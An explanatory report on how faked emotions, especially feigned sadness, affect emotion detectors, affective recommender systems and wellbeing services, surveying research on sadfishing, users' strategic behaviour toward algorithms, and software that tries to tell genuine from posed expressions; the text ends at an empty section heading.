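# Faked emotions and the systems that read them: how false sadness distorts detection, recommendations and wellbeing services

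## How do systems turn emotions into recommendations, and where can a false signal enter?

Affective computing, a name Rosalind Picard coined in 1997, is the branch of computer science that builds systems to recognise, interpret or simulate human emotion. One application is the affective recommender system, which picks songs, films, news or products for a person based partly on how that person seems to feel. It adds affective signals to the ratings, clicks and purchases that ordinary recommenders use. An affective signal is anything the system treats as evidence of emotion, such as a facial movement, a tone of voice, the wording of a post, a mood rating or a viewing pattern. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) reviews 207 papers on such systems, most of them published since 2015.

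People can fake nearly all of these signals. A listener can put on a gloomy voice, select a mood they don't feel or post a lament they don't mean. A feigned emotion is one that someone displays on purpose but does not feel, and its effect on a recommender depends a good deal on where it enters the system.

### From a sad signal to the next song

Suppose a music service tries to notice when a listener is sad and to choose songs accordingly. It has four steps to get through.

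1. Signal. The service records something the listener does, such as speaking, typing, skipping a track or choosing a mood from a menu.
2. Detector. A model, the emotion detector, converts the signal into a label or a score. Many detectors use a short list of categories, often the six "basic emotions" of the psychologist Paul Ekman: joy, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Others use scales, usually valence (how pleasant the state is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Sadness sits low on both.
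3. Stored estimate. The service saves the result in a profile, next to earlier readings and the listening history.
4. Choice. The service retrieves candidate songs by standard methods, such as looking up what people with similar histories liked, and then uses the emotional estimate to reorder them.

In the last step, the service retrieves songs and then ranks them, which Hasan and Bunescu give as the general pattern. This order limits what a false signal can do, because a song that was never retrieved cannot be ranked. Among the retrieved songs, the service weighs the emotional estimate against everything else in the profile. Suppose it scores each song as (1 − w) × preference + w × mood match, where w is the weight on emotion and every quantity runs from 0 to 1. For a listener whom the detector has labelled sad, an upbeat favourite has a preference of 0.8 and a mood match of 0, while a mournful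 song has 0.6 and 1. With w at 0.1, the favourite ranks higher, 0.72 to 0.64, even if the faked sadness fooled the detector completely. The mournful song ranks higher once w exceeds one sixth, and with w at 0.2 it leads 0.68 to 0.64.

No step in the process determines what a system should recommend to a sad user, either. Hasan and Bunescu mention amusing content for moments of sadness and nostalgic films for a lonely user. The same fake frown could therefore lead to more cheerful recommendations on one service and more wistful ones on another, and the person frowning may not know which to expect.

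Some systems skip the label altogether. One that Hasan and Bunescu describe, by Yousefian Jazi and colleagues, recommends music from four measurements of keyboard and mouse use: how many keys the person presses, how long each stays down, and the same two figures for mouse clicks. The system keeps a running average of these, an exponential moving average, which in its usual form is

new estimate = α × latest reading + (1 − α) × old estimate.

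With α at 0.2, a single false reading makes up a fifth of the estimate at first and about 2% after ten more readings. Each time the listener selects a track, the system also stores the current estimate with that track and a rating from one to five, inferred from clicks, plays and downloads. It makes recommendations by finding stored moments that resemble the present one and predicting ratings from them. These records do not fade in the same way as the estimate, so if a listener types listlessly as a joke while playing funeral marches, the system keeps a record linking the two.

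How long a false signal lasts also depends on the kind of state the system is designed to detect. Hasan and Bunescu borrow a typology from the psychologist Klaus Scherer, in which emotions are intense, short-lived responses to something in particular, moods are more diffuse and last longer, and attitudes are stable evaluations. A person might feel an emotion at the end of a film, be in a gloomy mood all week, and dislike sad films throughout. A system built around emotions should drop a faked one soon after the display ends. Mood-aware systems use lasting changes, such as a sustained rise in skin conductance or a shift in how long someone browses, so the faker has to keep up the act. Attitude-aware systems mostly mine reviews and posts, where one insincere paragraph can affect the results for as long as it stays in the data. Attitude-aware systems vastly outnumber the others in the literature,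 so most published work on affective recommendation concerns text, not faces. Hasan and Bunescu also find that researchers confuse models of mood with models of emotion, so a paper's label may not match what its system models.

### What services run and what they have only patented

Deezer, a music streaming company, has a mood-aware recommender called Flow Moods. The listener picks one of six moods, and the service filters its recommendations to match. A model sorts the songs by mood, using their audio and labels from Deezer's curators. The service doesn't detect the listener's own mood, so a listener can enter a false signal with one tap.

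Spotify holds a US patent, from a 2018 application, on processing a voice together with its background noise (Hulaud, 2021, *Identification of taste attributes from an audio signal*). Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify's latest invention monitors your speech, determines your emotional state* reports that the system would use intonation, stress and rhythm to classify a speaker as "happy, angry, afraid, sad or neutral". It would combine that result with the speaker's earlier requests, listening and rating history and friends' profiles, and then play or display the next track. The system would also use background noise, including traffic, other people talking and birdsong, so a recording playing in the room might create a false signal without anyone acting.

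The digital-rights group Access Now objected, and Spotify (2021) replied in a letter of 15 April that it had never implemented the technology in any product and had no plans to. Access Now's *Dear Spotify* (2021) records that a coalition of more than 180 musicians and human rights organisations then asked for a public promise never to use, license or sell it. Spotify's letter had not made that promise. It covers what the company had done by April 2021 and does not rule out later use.

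In *The Hidden Costs of Feeling Seen*, a report on fundamental rights in the European Union, Pereira and Rodrigues (2025) judged that emotion recognition was not yet widespread on entertainment platforms and social networks. The detectors themselves are easy to find. According to Prégent's doctoral thesis at Leiden University, *Emotional privacy* (2026), Amazon and Microsoft both launched services for reading emotion from faces in 2016, and in May 2024 OpenAI showed ChatGPT describing a researcher's mood from his expression. Employers are another likely market. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) names Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta among the companies interested in data on how people feel at work. None of this shows a large entertainment service choosing content based on users' faces or voices. On the big feeds, the signals that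 users can fake are mostly behavioural, such as viewing time.

### Two ways in: input manipulation and data poisoning

Input manipulation means falsifying what a finished model receives without changing the model. It enters at the first step of the chain. When a listener fakes a sigh into the microphone, the detector processes it like any other sigh. If the detector reads it as sadness, the error passes through the stored estimate to the choice of song. Once the sighing stops, the detector is as accurate as it was before.

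Data poisoning means placing false examples in the data from which a model learns. This happens before the model misjudges a user, and the effect lasts after the poisoning stops. At least two datasets in an affective recommender can be poisoned. One is the collection of labelled faces, voices or texts used to train the detector. Prégent notes that large companies can scrape training images from platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and Flickr, where anyone can post. False examples could clearly enter the data this way. The other dataset is the log of what people played in each apparent emotional state, which the service uses to learn what to recommend.

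For an ordinary user, input manipulation can turn into data poisoning without anyone intending it, because recommenders learn from the responses they get. Suppose someone feigns sadness on Monday. The service offers slow songs, and the user plays several, perhaps out of curiosity or because they are at the top of the list. The service logs the plays as approval. Its next model update includes this example of a "sad" user responding well to slow songs, and by Friday the user may get slow songs on weaker evidence of sadness than before. If the service trains one model on everybody's logs, the false record also slightly affects other users' recommendations. The size of that effect depends on the share of records that are false, so a coordinated group poses a very different problem from one person joking.

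### False faces, and what an honest one shows

People can falsify a facial expression in three ways. They can simulate an emotion when they feel none in particular, mask a felt emotion by showing a different one, or neutralise a felt emotion by keeping a blank face. Someone in an ordinary mood who turns down the corners of the mouth for the camera is simulating sadness, and someone secretly delighted who does the same is masking delight. A grieving person who smiles is also masking, and one who keeps a straight face is neutralising. For a service that detects sadness, the first two people produce false alarms and the other two produce misses. The misses matter most to a wellbeing service, because its purpose is to notice people in trouble.

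Prégent reports that engineers repeatedly worried, from the early days of emotion recognition, that people could conceal their true feelings, and that developers preferred theories that promised a way round the problem. They settled on Ekman's theory, which holds that each basic emotion has its own pattern of facial movement, the same across human populations. Ekman also developed the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks any expression down into muscle movements, so programmers had something definite to measure.

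Many emotion detectors learned from images of actors. The people who posed for the standard image collections were often told to pretend to feel a given emotion, and Prégent observes that the collections therefore often contained no genuine expressions. A detector trained on these images may well respond best to performed sadness, even though it is meant to find real sadness. Newer collections use video of spontaneous behaviour and add voice and text, which should reduce the problem.

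Even a system that read faces perfectly would only be reading a display, and psychologists have argued for about a century over how much a display reveals. The case for distinct, biologically grounded emotions has some experimental support. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* describes work by Shvimmer and colleagues, who filmed people's faces with ordinary, near-infrared and thermal cameras while they watched videos chosen to be neutral or to arouse disgust, joy, fear or sexual interest. Their software identified the correct one of the five states in 43.62% of cases, against 20% by chance, so the face does carry information about what a person is going through. But this is weak evidence that a webcam can detect sadness, because the software was wrong more often than right, sadness was not among the five states, and some of the information lay in blood flow and skin temperature, which other people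 cannot see.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, is the best-known critic of Ekman's view. She helped found the rival constructionist account, which holds that the brain uses context and past experience to assemble an emotion and its expression to suit the moment. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence and did not find a one-to-one match between expressions and emotions. They concluded that facial movements vary far more, and depend more on context, than the basic-emotion view allows. Barrett's favourite illustration is a close-up of Serena Williams just after she won the 2008 US Open, with her eyes shut tight and her mouth wide open, looking terrified.

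Some researchers hoped that machine learning would settle the matter. In a 2026 paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Barrett and colleagues examined machine-learning studies from both camps. According to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary of the paper, they found that the models merely reproduced the assumptions and examples their makers had put in. Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025) had demonstrated this with brain data in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*. They reanalysed data from a study that reported brain patterns matching 34 emotion categories, made fewer assumptions about what they would find, and did not recover the patterns. Barrett also co-wrote that paper, so it is not an independent check on her theory. In the 2026 paper, Barrett and colleagues propose testing the same varied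 data under competing theories and including voice, words and context, which Ekman's followers could accept.

The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. Ekman allowed for "display rules", social conventions about which emotions people show on their faces. The forum essay *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* argues that each is right about the position they attribute to the other, and that they contradict each other less than they suppose. Attempts to reconcile the two sides have not ended the argument. One by van Heijst and colleagues drew a reply from Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*.

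On the practical question for a recommender, Barrett has the stronger case. According to InternetUA's report on the 2026 paper, people in Western studies scowl in 35% of the moments when they are angry. A detector that equated scowling with anger would therefore miss 65% of anger, even if it read every face correctly and nobody tried to deceive it. The figure for sadness may differ. Feigning works under either theory. If the patterns are fixed, an actor knows exactly what to reproduce. If they vary, a detector that relies on stereotypes will still accept a stereotyped expression. In 2020, a Canon subsidiary in Beijing fitted its office doors with cameras that opened them in response to a smile, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). Such a system does not distinguish a happy employee from one who smiles only to get in.

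### Measuring the distortion

Detectors also misread honest people, so not every wrong output is due to fakery. Distortion is the difference between what a system outputs with the false signal and what it would have output without it. The baseline is the system's own normal behaviour, which may itself be poor. Researchers measure distortion in four main ways, each suited to a particular stage of the process.

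The change in error rate applies to detectors. If a detector mislabels 20% of untouched recordings and 55% of manipulated ones, the change is 35 percentage points. With feigned emotion, the error rate depends on whether researchers count the displayed emotion or the felt one as correct. If a cheerful person acts sad and the detector outputs "sad", it has classified the display correctly but not the feeling, so two studies could report opposite results from the same recordings.

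Attack success rate, the share of manipulated inputs that produce the output the attacker wanted, also applies to detectors and chatbots. It is a stricter test than error rate because if the attacker wants "sad" and the detector wrongly outputs "afraid", that counts as an error but not as a success. The rate can overstate the attack's effect if it includes inputs that the detector would have labelled "sad" anyway.

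The natural way to measure the effect on one person's feed is the change in the share of sad videos. If they go from 6 in every 100 videos to 15, their share has risen by nine percentage points, or to two and a half times what it was. Both descriptions are correct, but they give different impressions. Feeds also change on their own, so a sound study needs a second test account (an account researchers run to imitate a user) that behaves identically except for the false signal.

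The last measure is the change in an item's rank, which suits attacks meant to change what other people see. The number of places gained doesn't show how many more people will see the item. A song that climbs 32 places, from 40th to 8th, may now appear on the first screen, while hardly anyone will notice one that climbs 400 places, from 900th to 500th.

A result on one of these measures does not establish a result on another. In the toy music service above, with a weight of 0.1 on emotion, an attacker could have a 100% attack success rate against the detector and the upbeat favourite would still play next.

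## Who gives emotion-reading systems false signals, and why?

Much of the faked emotion that reaches a detector is meant for other people. A teenager who exaggerates a bad week online wants friends to reply. The platform's software may also mark the teenager as sad and change the feed, but that is a side effect. Other people fake emotions to influence the software itself, and their motives fall roughly into five groups.

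| Motive | Who the false signal is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy or service | Usually other people, sometimes a machine that controls access to help | Exaggerating distress in a post, or sounding furious so that an automated phone line passes the call to a person |
| Steering one's own recommendations | The machine | Liking a song one dislikes to get more of its genre |
| Satisfying an employer's or interviewer's software | The machine, and the manager who sees its scores | Smiling at a webcam throughout a shift |
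| Privacy | The machine and the company that runs it | Flattening one's voice when talking to an assistant |
| Harming a product or platform | The machine, as a way to reach its owner or other users | Logging false moods in bulk |

The groups overlap, since a worker who keeps up a pleasant expression may be both pleasing the employer and hiding a private worry. The audience determines when the faking stops. Someone who fakes an emotion to influence a recommender will presumably stop if the recommendations don't change, but that gives someone performing for friends no reason to stop.

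No published study seems to have measured how often people fake an emotion to change what a service shows them. The closest research measures sympathy-seeking, clicks or the way people describe themselves. It covers only the signals people give, not whether a detector picks up a faked emotion and the service then recommends something different.

### Sadfishing

The word "sadfishing" dates from January 2019, when the journalist Rebecca Reid used it in an article about Kendall Jenner's Instagram posts on her acne. Researchers have since used it in two senses. *Psychologists have started to examine why people engage in "sad-fishing"* (Staloch, 2022) summarises a study by Cara Petrofes and colleagues, who use the word to mean exaggerating one's emotional state online to win sympathy. *Adolescent sadfishing on social media* (Shabahang, Shim and colleagues, 2023) uses it for any post about personal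 troubles that is meant to attract sympathy and attention, exaggerated or not. Only the first sense necessarily involves faking, and even then the person may be sad, though less so than the post suggests.

Shabahang and colleagues gave a five-item questionnaire to 345 teenagers in the Iranian city of Rasht, all of whom posted on social media at least once a week. The teenagers rated statements such as "I seek compassion by posting my negative emotions on social media" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Totals could range from 5 to 25, and the average was 6.96, or about 1.4 per statement, so the typical respondent almost entirely denied the behaviour. Teenagers may underreport it because it is embarrassing. Shabahang and colleagues also cite an estimate that about 13% of teenagers post about their personal problems, but that figure includes those who post sincerely.

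Teenagers with higher sadfishing scores reported more depression (a correlation of 0.55) and more anxiety (0.53), and felt less supported by their families (−0.49). Attention-seeking correlated more weakly with sadfishing (0.28), although it predicted sadfishing about as well as anxiety did once the analysis allowed for the other factors. Teenagers who post for sympathy tend to feel worse than those who don't, so a system that labels them sad based on their posts will often be right.

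Petrofes and colleagues recruited 347 people through social media and around a large American university, asked when they would feel compelled to exaggerate their mental health online, and used the answers to sort them into sadfishers and others. The sadfishers scored slightly higher on anxious attachment, a tendency to worry about being abandoned, but Staloch reports that the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups felt equally well supported, unlike in Iran. The question was hypothetical, so the answers don't show how often anyone had exaggerated.

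There is more direct testimony about the harm done by accusations of sadfishing. In 2019 the Headmasters' and Headmistresses' Conference, which represents British private-school heads, published a report on pupils' digital lives. Digital Awareness UK, which wrote it, had spoken to more than 50,000 pupils aged 11 to 16, in state as well as independent schools, according to IE Today's *'Sadfishing' affecting teenage mental wellbeing*. The BBC's *'Sadfishing' social media warning from school heads* reported the heads' warning that others often overlooked or even bullied pupils with real problems. One pupil had posted about "feeling really down" and got plenty of likes and comments, but the next day at school some people said it was sadfishing. Neither article says how many of the pupils had faced such an accusation.

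In Rasht, 75% of the teenagers said they had never been criticised after posting about their struggles, and 65% said they had never felt unsupported. But most of them hardly sadfished, so there may have been little to criticise. Shabahang and colleagues also suggest that hardship in Iran may have made teenagers there more accepting of negative emotions. If so, the figures would not apply to Britain.

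In *Understanding the countermovement to online presentations of psychiatric disorder*, Bell, White and Foulkes (2025) analysed 850,274 comments from a Reddit forum where almost 300,000 members share examples of people they believe are faking disorders. The researchers used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together, and settled on 15 topics. Autism, tics and dissociative identity disorder each had a topic, while anxiety and depression appeared in one about making mental illness "quirky". Members mostly discussed conditions that clinicians now diagnose much more often in young people. The comments are evidence of how much people suspect faking, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, because the researchers could not tell which of the accused were really faking.

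Accusations of faking could also affect the software. If they lead people in distress to post less, a wellbeing service that reads posts will miss some of those people, even if no faker has fooled it. This seems plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

### Listeners who adjust to the algorithm

Designers of recommender systems usually assume that a like reflects what someone thinks of a song, whichever algorithm chose it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption with a custom-built music player. The researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657, who each listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, one group read that the player would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another read that it would give more weight to time spent on each song, and a third received no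 explanation. Separately, half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed the researchers were studying the general public's taste. The player chose every song in these sessions at random, so the differences between groups came from what people believed about the algorithm.

People who thought that likes mattered most rated an average of 11.7 songs, against 6.4 for people who thought that time mattered most. Those who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped 3 more within the first five seconds. They also used the player's other controls more, although the instructions never mentioned the pause and back buttons. This suggests that they weren't all just doing what the experimenters seemed to want, though some may have been. Older participants adapted too. People who believed that listening time mattered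 varied it more from song to song, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Someone who rates more songs because ratings count may still rate every one honestly, which would improve the recommender. But in the survey that followed, some participants described giving false signals. One hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Another liked YouTube videos they disliked, disliked ones they enjoyed, and left the room with something playing, all to stop the site from pigeonholing them.

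Cen and colleagues report that about 47% of participants described strategic behaviour on real platforms, but that number is unreliable. They had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions. The question also gave people examples of strategic behaviour to agree with. And the category included people who only avoided clicking on an advertisement, which withholds a signal without falsifying one. The answers closest to emotion came from people who keep separate accounts for different "moods", which probably helps a recommender more than it misleads it.

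Some users try to shape other people's feeds as well as their own. Of the 100 people surveyed in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), most had acted strategically to shape their own recommendations, and 32 had interacted with something, or deliberately not interacted, to influence what others saw. One ignored a sensational news post on Facebook, hoping the platform would show it to fewer people.

People will give up money to influence what an AI learns. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and stakes of $1 to $6, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants who believed their choices would train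 an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. A company that trained on those choices would overestimate how often people reject unfair offers in ordinary life.

Researchers could easily extend the music-player experiment to emotion. They could tell half of the listeners that the player picks songs based on the mood they select from a menu, tell the other half that the menu is only for research, and compare the selected moods with a separate, private measure of how everyone feels. Until someone does this, the share of listeners who would fake sadness to get a better playlist is unknown, and the 47% figure is not an estimate of it.

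### Applicants and employees

People have more at stake when software helps decide who gets a job. In 12 studies with 13,342 participants, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025, *AI assessment changes human behavior*) find that people who expect an AI to assess them play down emotion and intuition and present themselves as more analytical.

In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college, with either an AI or a person assessing how they approached a task. On a scale from 1 to 7, the AI group rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82) than the other group did. Both differences are a little over 0.4 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the AI group would have a higher analytical score than about two thirds of the other group.

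In a larger study, people who described themselves without any assessment averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 under human assessment and 5.85 under AI assessment. So people also adjust their answers for human assessors, but less. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of the participants would get through with an AI assessor but not with a human one. That figure depends on a hypothetical cut-off, although other cut-offs gave similar patterns.

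The effect shrank when the setting became more realistic. On the freelancing site Upwork, 278 people applied to two job postings that looked identical except that one had an AI assessor and the other a human. Applicants to the AI-assessed job again rated themselves as more analytical (4.41 versus 4.02, a quarter of a standard deviation), but the researchers could not guarantee random assignment. In a survey of 1,421 applicants who had played a recruitment company's assessment games, those who suspected an algorithm was more involved also reported adjusting their behaviour slightly more (a correlation of 0.12).

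All of these are self-descriptions, not measurements of faces or voices, and an applicant who claims to be analytical is not necessarily faking an emotion. The shift occurred because people assumed that an AI gives weight to analysis and ignores feeling. When participants were asked to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuitions too, the effect reversed, and they presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people facing a human assessor. A service that advertises its ability to read emotion may therefore get more emotional displays from its users than one that doesn't, and some of the extra emotion may be faked.

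For people already in a job, the evidence is mostly about what they expect to do. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers for *Emotion AI at Work* (2023). The workers saw emotion-reading software as a deep violation of privacy. The researchers concluded that it could enforce emotional labour, the effort of displaying the feelings a job demands, and that workers might perform those feelings to keep their real ones private. Fifteen interviews can reveal a motive but not how common it is. The Institute for the Future of Work's *When machines misread our feelings* (2025), an opinion piece that offers no data, predicts that employees may feign positivity, students may mask confusion and customers may smile for discounts.

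### Hiding from the system, or damaging it

The simplest way to keep a feeling private is to withhold the signal. Cen and colleagues' participants opened private browsing windows for embarrassing searches and used spare accounts for links from friends. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes earlier research on social media users who wrote in coded language, or stopped using a platform, when they thought its moderation unfairly removed posts about marginalised identities. Coded language gives software a false signal, but people who know the code can still understand it.

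Software can do the same for a voice. Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle's *Emotionless* (2019) describes a program that sits between the user and a voice assistant's cloud service. It alters each recording with voice conversion, which changes how a voice sounds while trying to preserve the words. In tests, this reduced identification of the speaker's emotion by about 96%. The user doesn't have to fake a tone of voice, and anyone else in the room still hears the sadness. In the terms used earlier for faces, the program neutralises the emotion, so a wellbeing service would miss a distressed user who had installed it to hide their emotions from advertisers.

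Of the motives for sending false signals, harm has the least evidence about individuals. The people in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* who tried to influence other people's feeds gave reasons such as limiting misinformation or helping users in need, but a platform might not be able to tell them from someone trying to bury a rival's post by looking at its logs. A resentful user can fill their own profile with false moods, but damaging a large service takes allies or many fake accounts.

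## Can software tell feigned sadness from real sadness?

A service could ignore faked sadness if its software recognised it. The software would need an authenticity detector, which estimates whether a person feels the emotion they show, as well as the usual emotion detector. Researchers have been building authenticity detectors for more than twenty years, mostly for smiles. The few results on sad faces are better than guessing, but a service that relied on these detectors would label far more genuinely sad people than fakers as faking. The results cover only the detectors' accuracy, so they don't show how missing a fake affects recommendations.

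### Muscles, timing and leaks

The oldest idea is that people cannot move certain facial muscles at will. Duchenne de Boulogne, a nineteenth-century French scientist, observed that a smile of enjoyment uses two muscles. One pulls up the corners of the mouth. The other, the orbicularis oculi, lifts the cheeks and wrinkles the skin beside the eyes. On this view, a polite smile does not use the second muscle. For sadness, Charles Darwin pointed to the muscles that draw the brows together and pull the corners of the mouth down.

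Some of the best evidence on sad faces comes from murder cases. For *Darwin the Detective*, ten Brinke, Porter and Baker (2011) collected videos of 52 people pleading on television for the return of a missing relative or for information. Courts later convicted half of them of killing that relative. A trained coder who did not know which pleas were deceptive recorded the facial muscle movements in 23,622 frames. The corners of the mouth turned down at some point in 22 of the 26 honest pleas but only 13 of the 26 deceptive ones. More of the killers raised the whole forehead (14, against 4 of the honest pleaders), which looks more like surprise than grief, and more of them smiled (15 against 5).

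Each of these cues, used alone, sorts only 67% to 69% of the pleaders correctly. The rate would probably be lower for other people, because the researchers calculated it on the same people in whom they had found the cues. The honest pleaders were mostly parents of a missing child, while the killers were mostly the victim's partner, so some of the difference between the groups may have nothing to do with lying. Raising only the inner ends of the eyebrows, a movement that psychologists associate with grief, did not distinguish the groups. The killers were also under enormous pressure. Faking a sad face for a music app is closer to an everyday lie, and Ten Brinke and colleagues expect everyday lies to produce few visible signs or none.

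Most software also analyses timing. It divides an expression into an onset, when the muscles contract, an apex, when the face holds its position, and an offset, when it relaxes. *Detection of Genuine and Posed Facial Expressions of Emotion*, a 2020 review by Jia, Wang and colleagues, reports that spontaneous smiles are smaller than deliberate ones and that their size is more consistently related to their duration. In 2003 Cohn and Schmidt classified 93% of smiles correctly from the size and timing of the onset. Deliberate eyebrow raises also tend to be faster, larger and briefer than spontaneous ones. But *Expression Authenticity* (Zloteanu and Krumhuber, 2021) concludes that timing differences are subtle and vary from one emotion to another, so a program trained to detect fake smiles may be poor at detecting fake frowns.

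The last cue is leakage, in which the felt emotion briefly shows through the false one. The best-known example is Ekman's micro-expressions, which last a fraction of a second. Experiments before the study of televised pleas had found that subtle leaks were more common in false expressions than in real ones, but that doesn't make them a reliable way to judge individuals. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* (2026) reports that the US Transportation Security Administration spent $900 million between 2007 and 2013 training staff to spot potential terrorists by 94 criteria, including micro-expressions, without first showing that the method worked. Even a real leak can have more than one cause, since a flicker of fear on a sad face might mean that the person is faking, or that the person is sad and also afraid.

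### The trouble with the eye muscle

The best known of these cues, movement of the muscle around the eye, has proved less reliable than first thought. *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles* reports the older view, from Frank and Ekman, that only about 20% of people can control this muscle voluntarily. *Automatic Recognition of Facial Displays of Unfelt Emotions* (Kulkarni, Corneanu and colleagues, 2017) cites later research, including a study in which 60% of untrained participants could do so and a database in which 67% of 105 posed smiles involved the muscle. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a 2009 paper in which people produced smiles involving this muscle just as often when they pretended to be amused as when they were amused.

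People also crinkle their eyes when they are having a bad time, according to studies cited in *Analysis of eye movements in the judgment of enjoyment and non-enjoyment smiles*. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express*, a commentary that re-examined the literature, found no empirical article that fully supported reading eye-crinkling smiles purely as signs of felt pleasure.

Some researchers still use the eye-muscle rule for smiles, for want of a better one. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) counts a smile as posed if the lip corners rise and the lips part but the eye muscle stays still. The same audit found no consistent method of identifying posed expressions of other emotions, so sadness lacks even a flawed rule. One possible sign of real sadness is contraction of the muscle that deepens the fold between the nose and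 the corner of the mouth. It often contracts in sadness, and Kulkarni and colleagues report that only 20% of untrained participants could use it deliberately. A contraction might therefore be some evidence that sadness is real, but its absence would mean little because many sad people may not use the muscle either. Zloteanu and Krumhuber find no strong support, in the laboratory or outside it, for the idea that certain muscles reliably show that an emotion is real.

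An emotional display can be both real and performed. Someone who laughs harder because friends are watching is amused but is also putting on a show. The laugh is genuine if "genuine" means that the display matches the feeling, but posed if it means that the display is involuntary. Similarly, many sadfishers are sad but exaggerate it, so a detector that must label them "real" or "fake" has no correct answer.

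### The SASE-FE recordings

Kulkarni and colleagues created SASE-FE, a dataset of people displaying emotions they feel and emotions they don't. They recorded 54 people aged 19 to 36. Each participant watched short film clips that psychologists had selected to induce a particular emotion and displayed that emotion to a camera. They then returned to a neutral face and displayed a contrasting emotion. To feign sadness, participants watched something happy and then acted sad, which is a form of masking. Each person supplied six genuine and six unfelt displays, one of each for happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, contempt and surprise. The researchers dropped five recordings that broke the protocol and kept 643, each three to four seconds long.

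Participants didn't know beforehand that a second display would follow the first, though presumably they expected it after a round or two. They also produced the "genuine" expressions on request, after watching a film clip meant to make them feel the emotion, so the label "genuine" is slightly too strong. Most said they had felt the emotion, but the researchers did not record their answers.

The software tracks 68 points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, from frame to frame. A neural network extracts visual features around each point, and a classifier uses the combined pattern to decide whether the display is genuine or unfelt. The results were as follows.

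| Emotion | Accuracy on genuine displays | Accuracy on unfelt displays |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 76.7% | 65.4% |
| Anger | 72.5% | 66.3% |
| Sadness | 71.5% | 61.3% |
| Surprise | 71.3% | 63.4% |
| Disgust | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Contempt | 63.4% | 58.3% |

The software appears to have correctly identified 71.5% of the real sad displays and 61.3% of the feigned ones. The average is about 66%, compared with 50% for random guessing. For every emotion, the software did worse on the unfelt displays, which are the ones a service would want to catch.

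These percentages look more precise than they are. Kulkarni and colleagues describe training on 40 people, tuning on five and testing on another five. They also mention holding out one person at a time, and don't make clear which method produced the figures for sadness. If it was the five-person test, the figures come from about ten sad clips.

The participants also had little practice at faking emotions. Kulkarni and colleagues decided against repeating the sessions, partly because participants might have learned to simulate the expressions better. Someone who fakes a sad face for the same app every evening gets that practice.

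In a separate test, the software correctly named the emotion in 80.3% of genuine displays and 73.6% of unfelt ones. It often confused unfelt sadness with unfelt anger, but confused genuine sadness and anger less often. An ordinary emotion detector may therefore label some people who act sad as angry. These results complicate the suspicion that detectors respond best to performed emotion, at least when the performers are amateurs.

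### A contest, and hands in ice water

SASE-FE also supplied the data for a 2017 contest on real and fake emotions held by ChaLearn, an organiser of machine-learning competitions. Two entries tied for first place with 66.67%, and the others in Kulkarni and colleagues' list scored 65%, 61.7% and 51.7%. These scores match 40, 39, 37 and 31 correct answers out of 60 clips, the number that five people would supply. If the test set had 60 clips, a single clip separated the winners from third place, and the winning score has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, even when clips of the same person are treated as independent.

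The entrants' task isn't entirely clear. Kulkarni and colleagues describe the scores as results for choosing among 12 classes, a real and a fake version of each of six emotions, where guessing would score about 8%. Jia and colleagues list one of the winning scores as accuracy at telling genuine from posed emotion, where guessing would score 50%. The contest's name, Real Versus Fake Expressed Emotion, suggests the two-way task, in which case the weakest entry was barely better than chance. Jia and colleagues report published results on SASE-FE of about 67% to 73%.

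A better-known success was in detecting faked pain. Marian Bartlett and colleagues filmed people with a hand in ice water and people pretending to be in pain, then tested whether human observers and a program that tracks facial movements could tell them apart. University at Buffalo's *OUCH! Computer system spots fake expressions of pain better than people* (2014) reports that the 205 observers, across two experiments, did no better than chance before training and reached only 55% accuracy after it. The program reached 85%. Its most useful cue was the mouth, which fakers open too regularly and with too little variation.

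*Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, a review, still cites the result, along with a similar experiment on 26 people in which software scored 88% and human observers 49%. But some of the researchers who ran the test had also developed the program, and ice water causes a sudden, strong sensation that begins at a known moment, while sadness rarely starts that way. The researchers left for later work the question of whether fake sadness is too regular in the same way.

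Software can also outperform people without being very accurate. *Focusing on Mouth Movement to Improve Genuine Smile Recognition* reports that people's accuracy at recognising genuine smiles is around 55% in some studies and closer to 70% in others. The SASE-FE software's 66% accuracy for sadness is in roughly the same range.

### New people and new recordings

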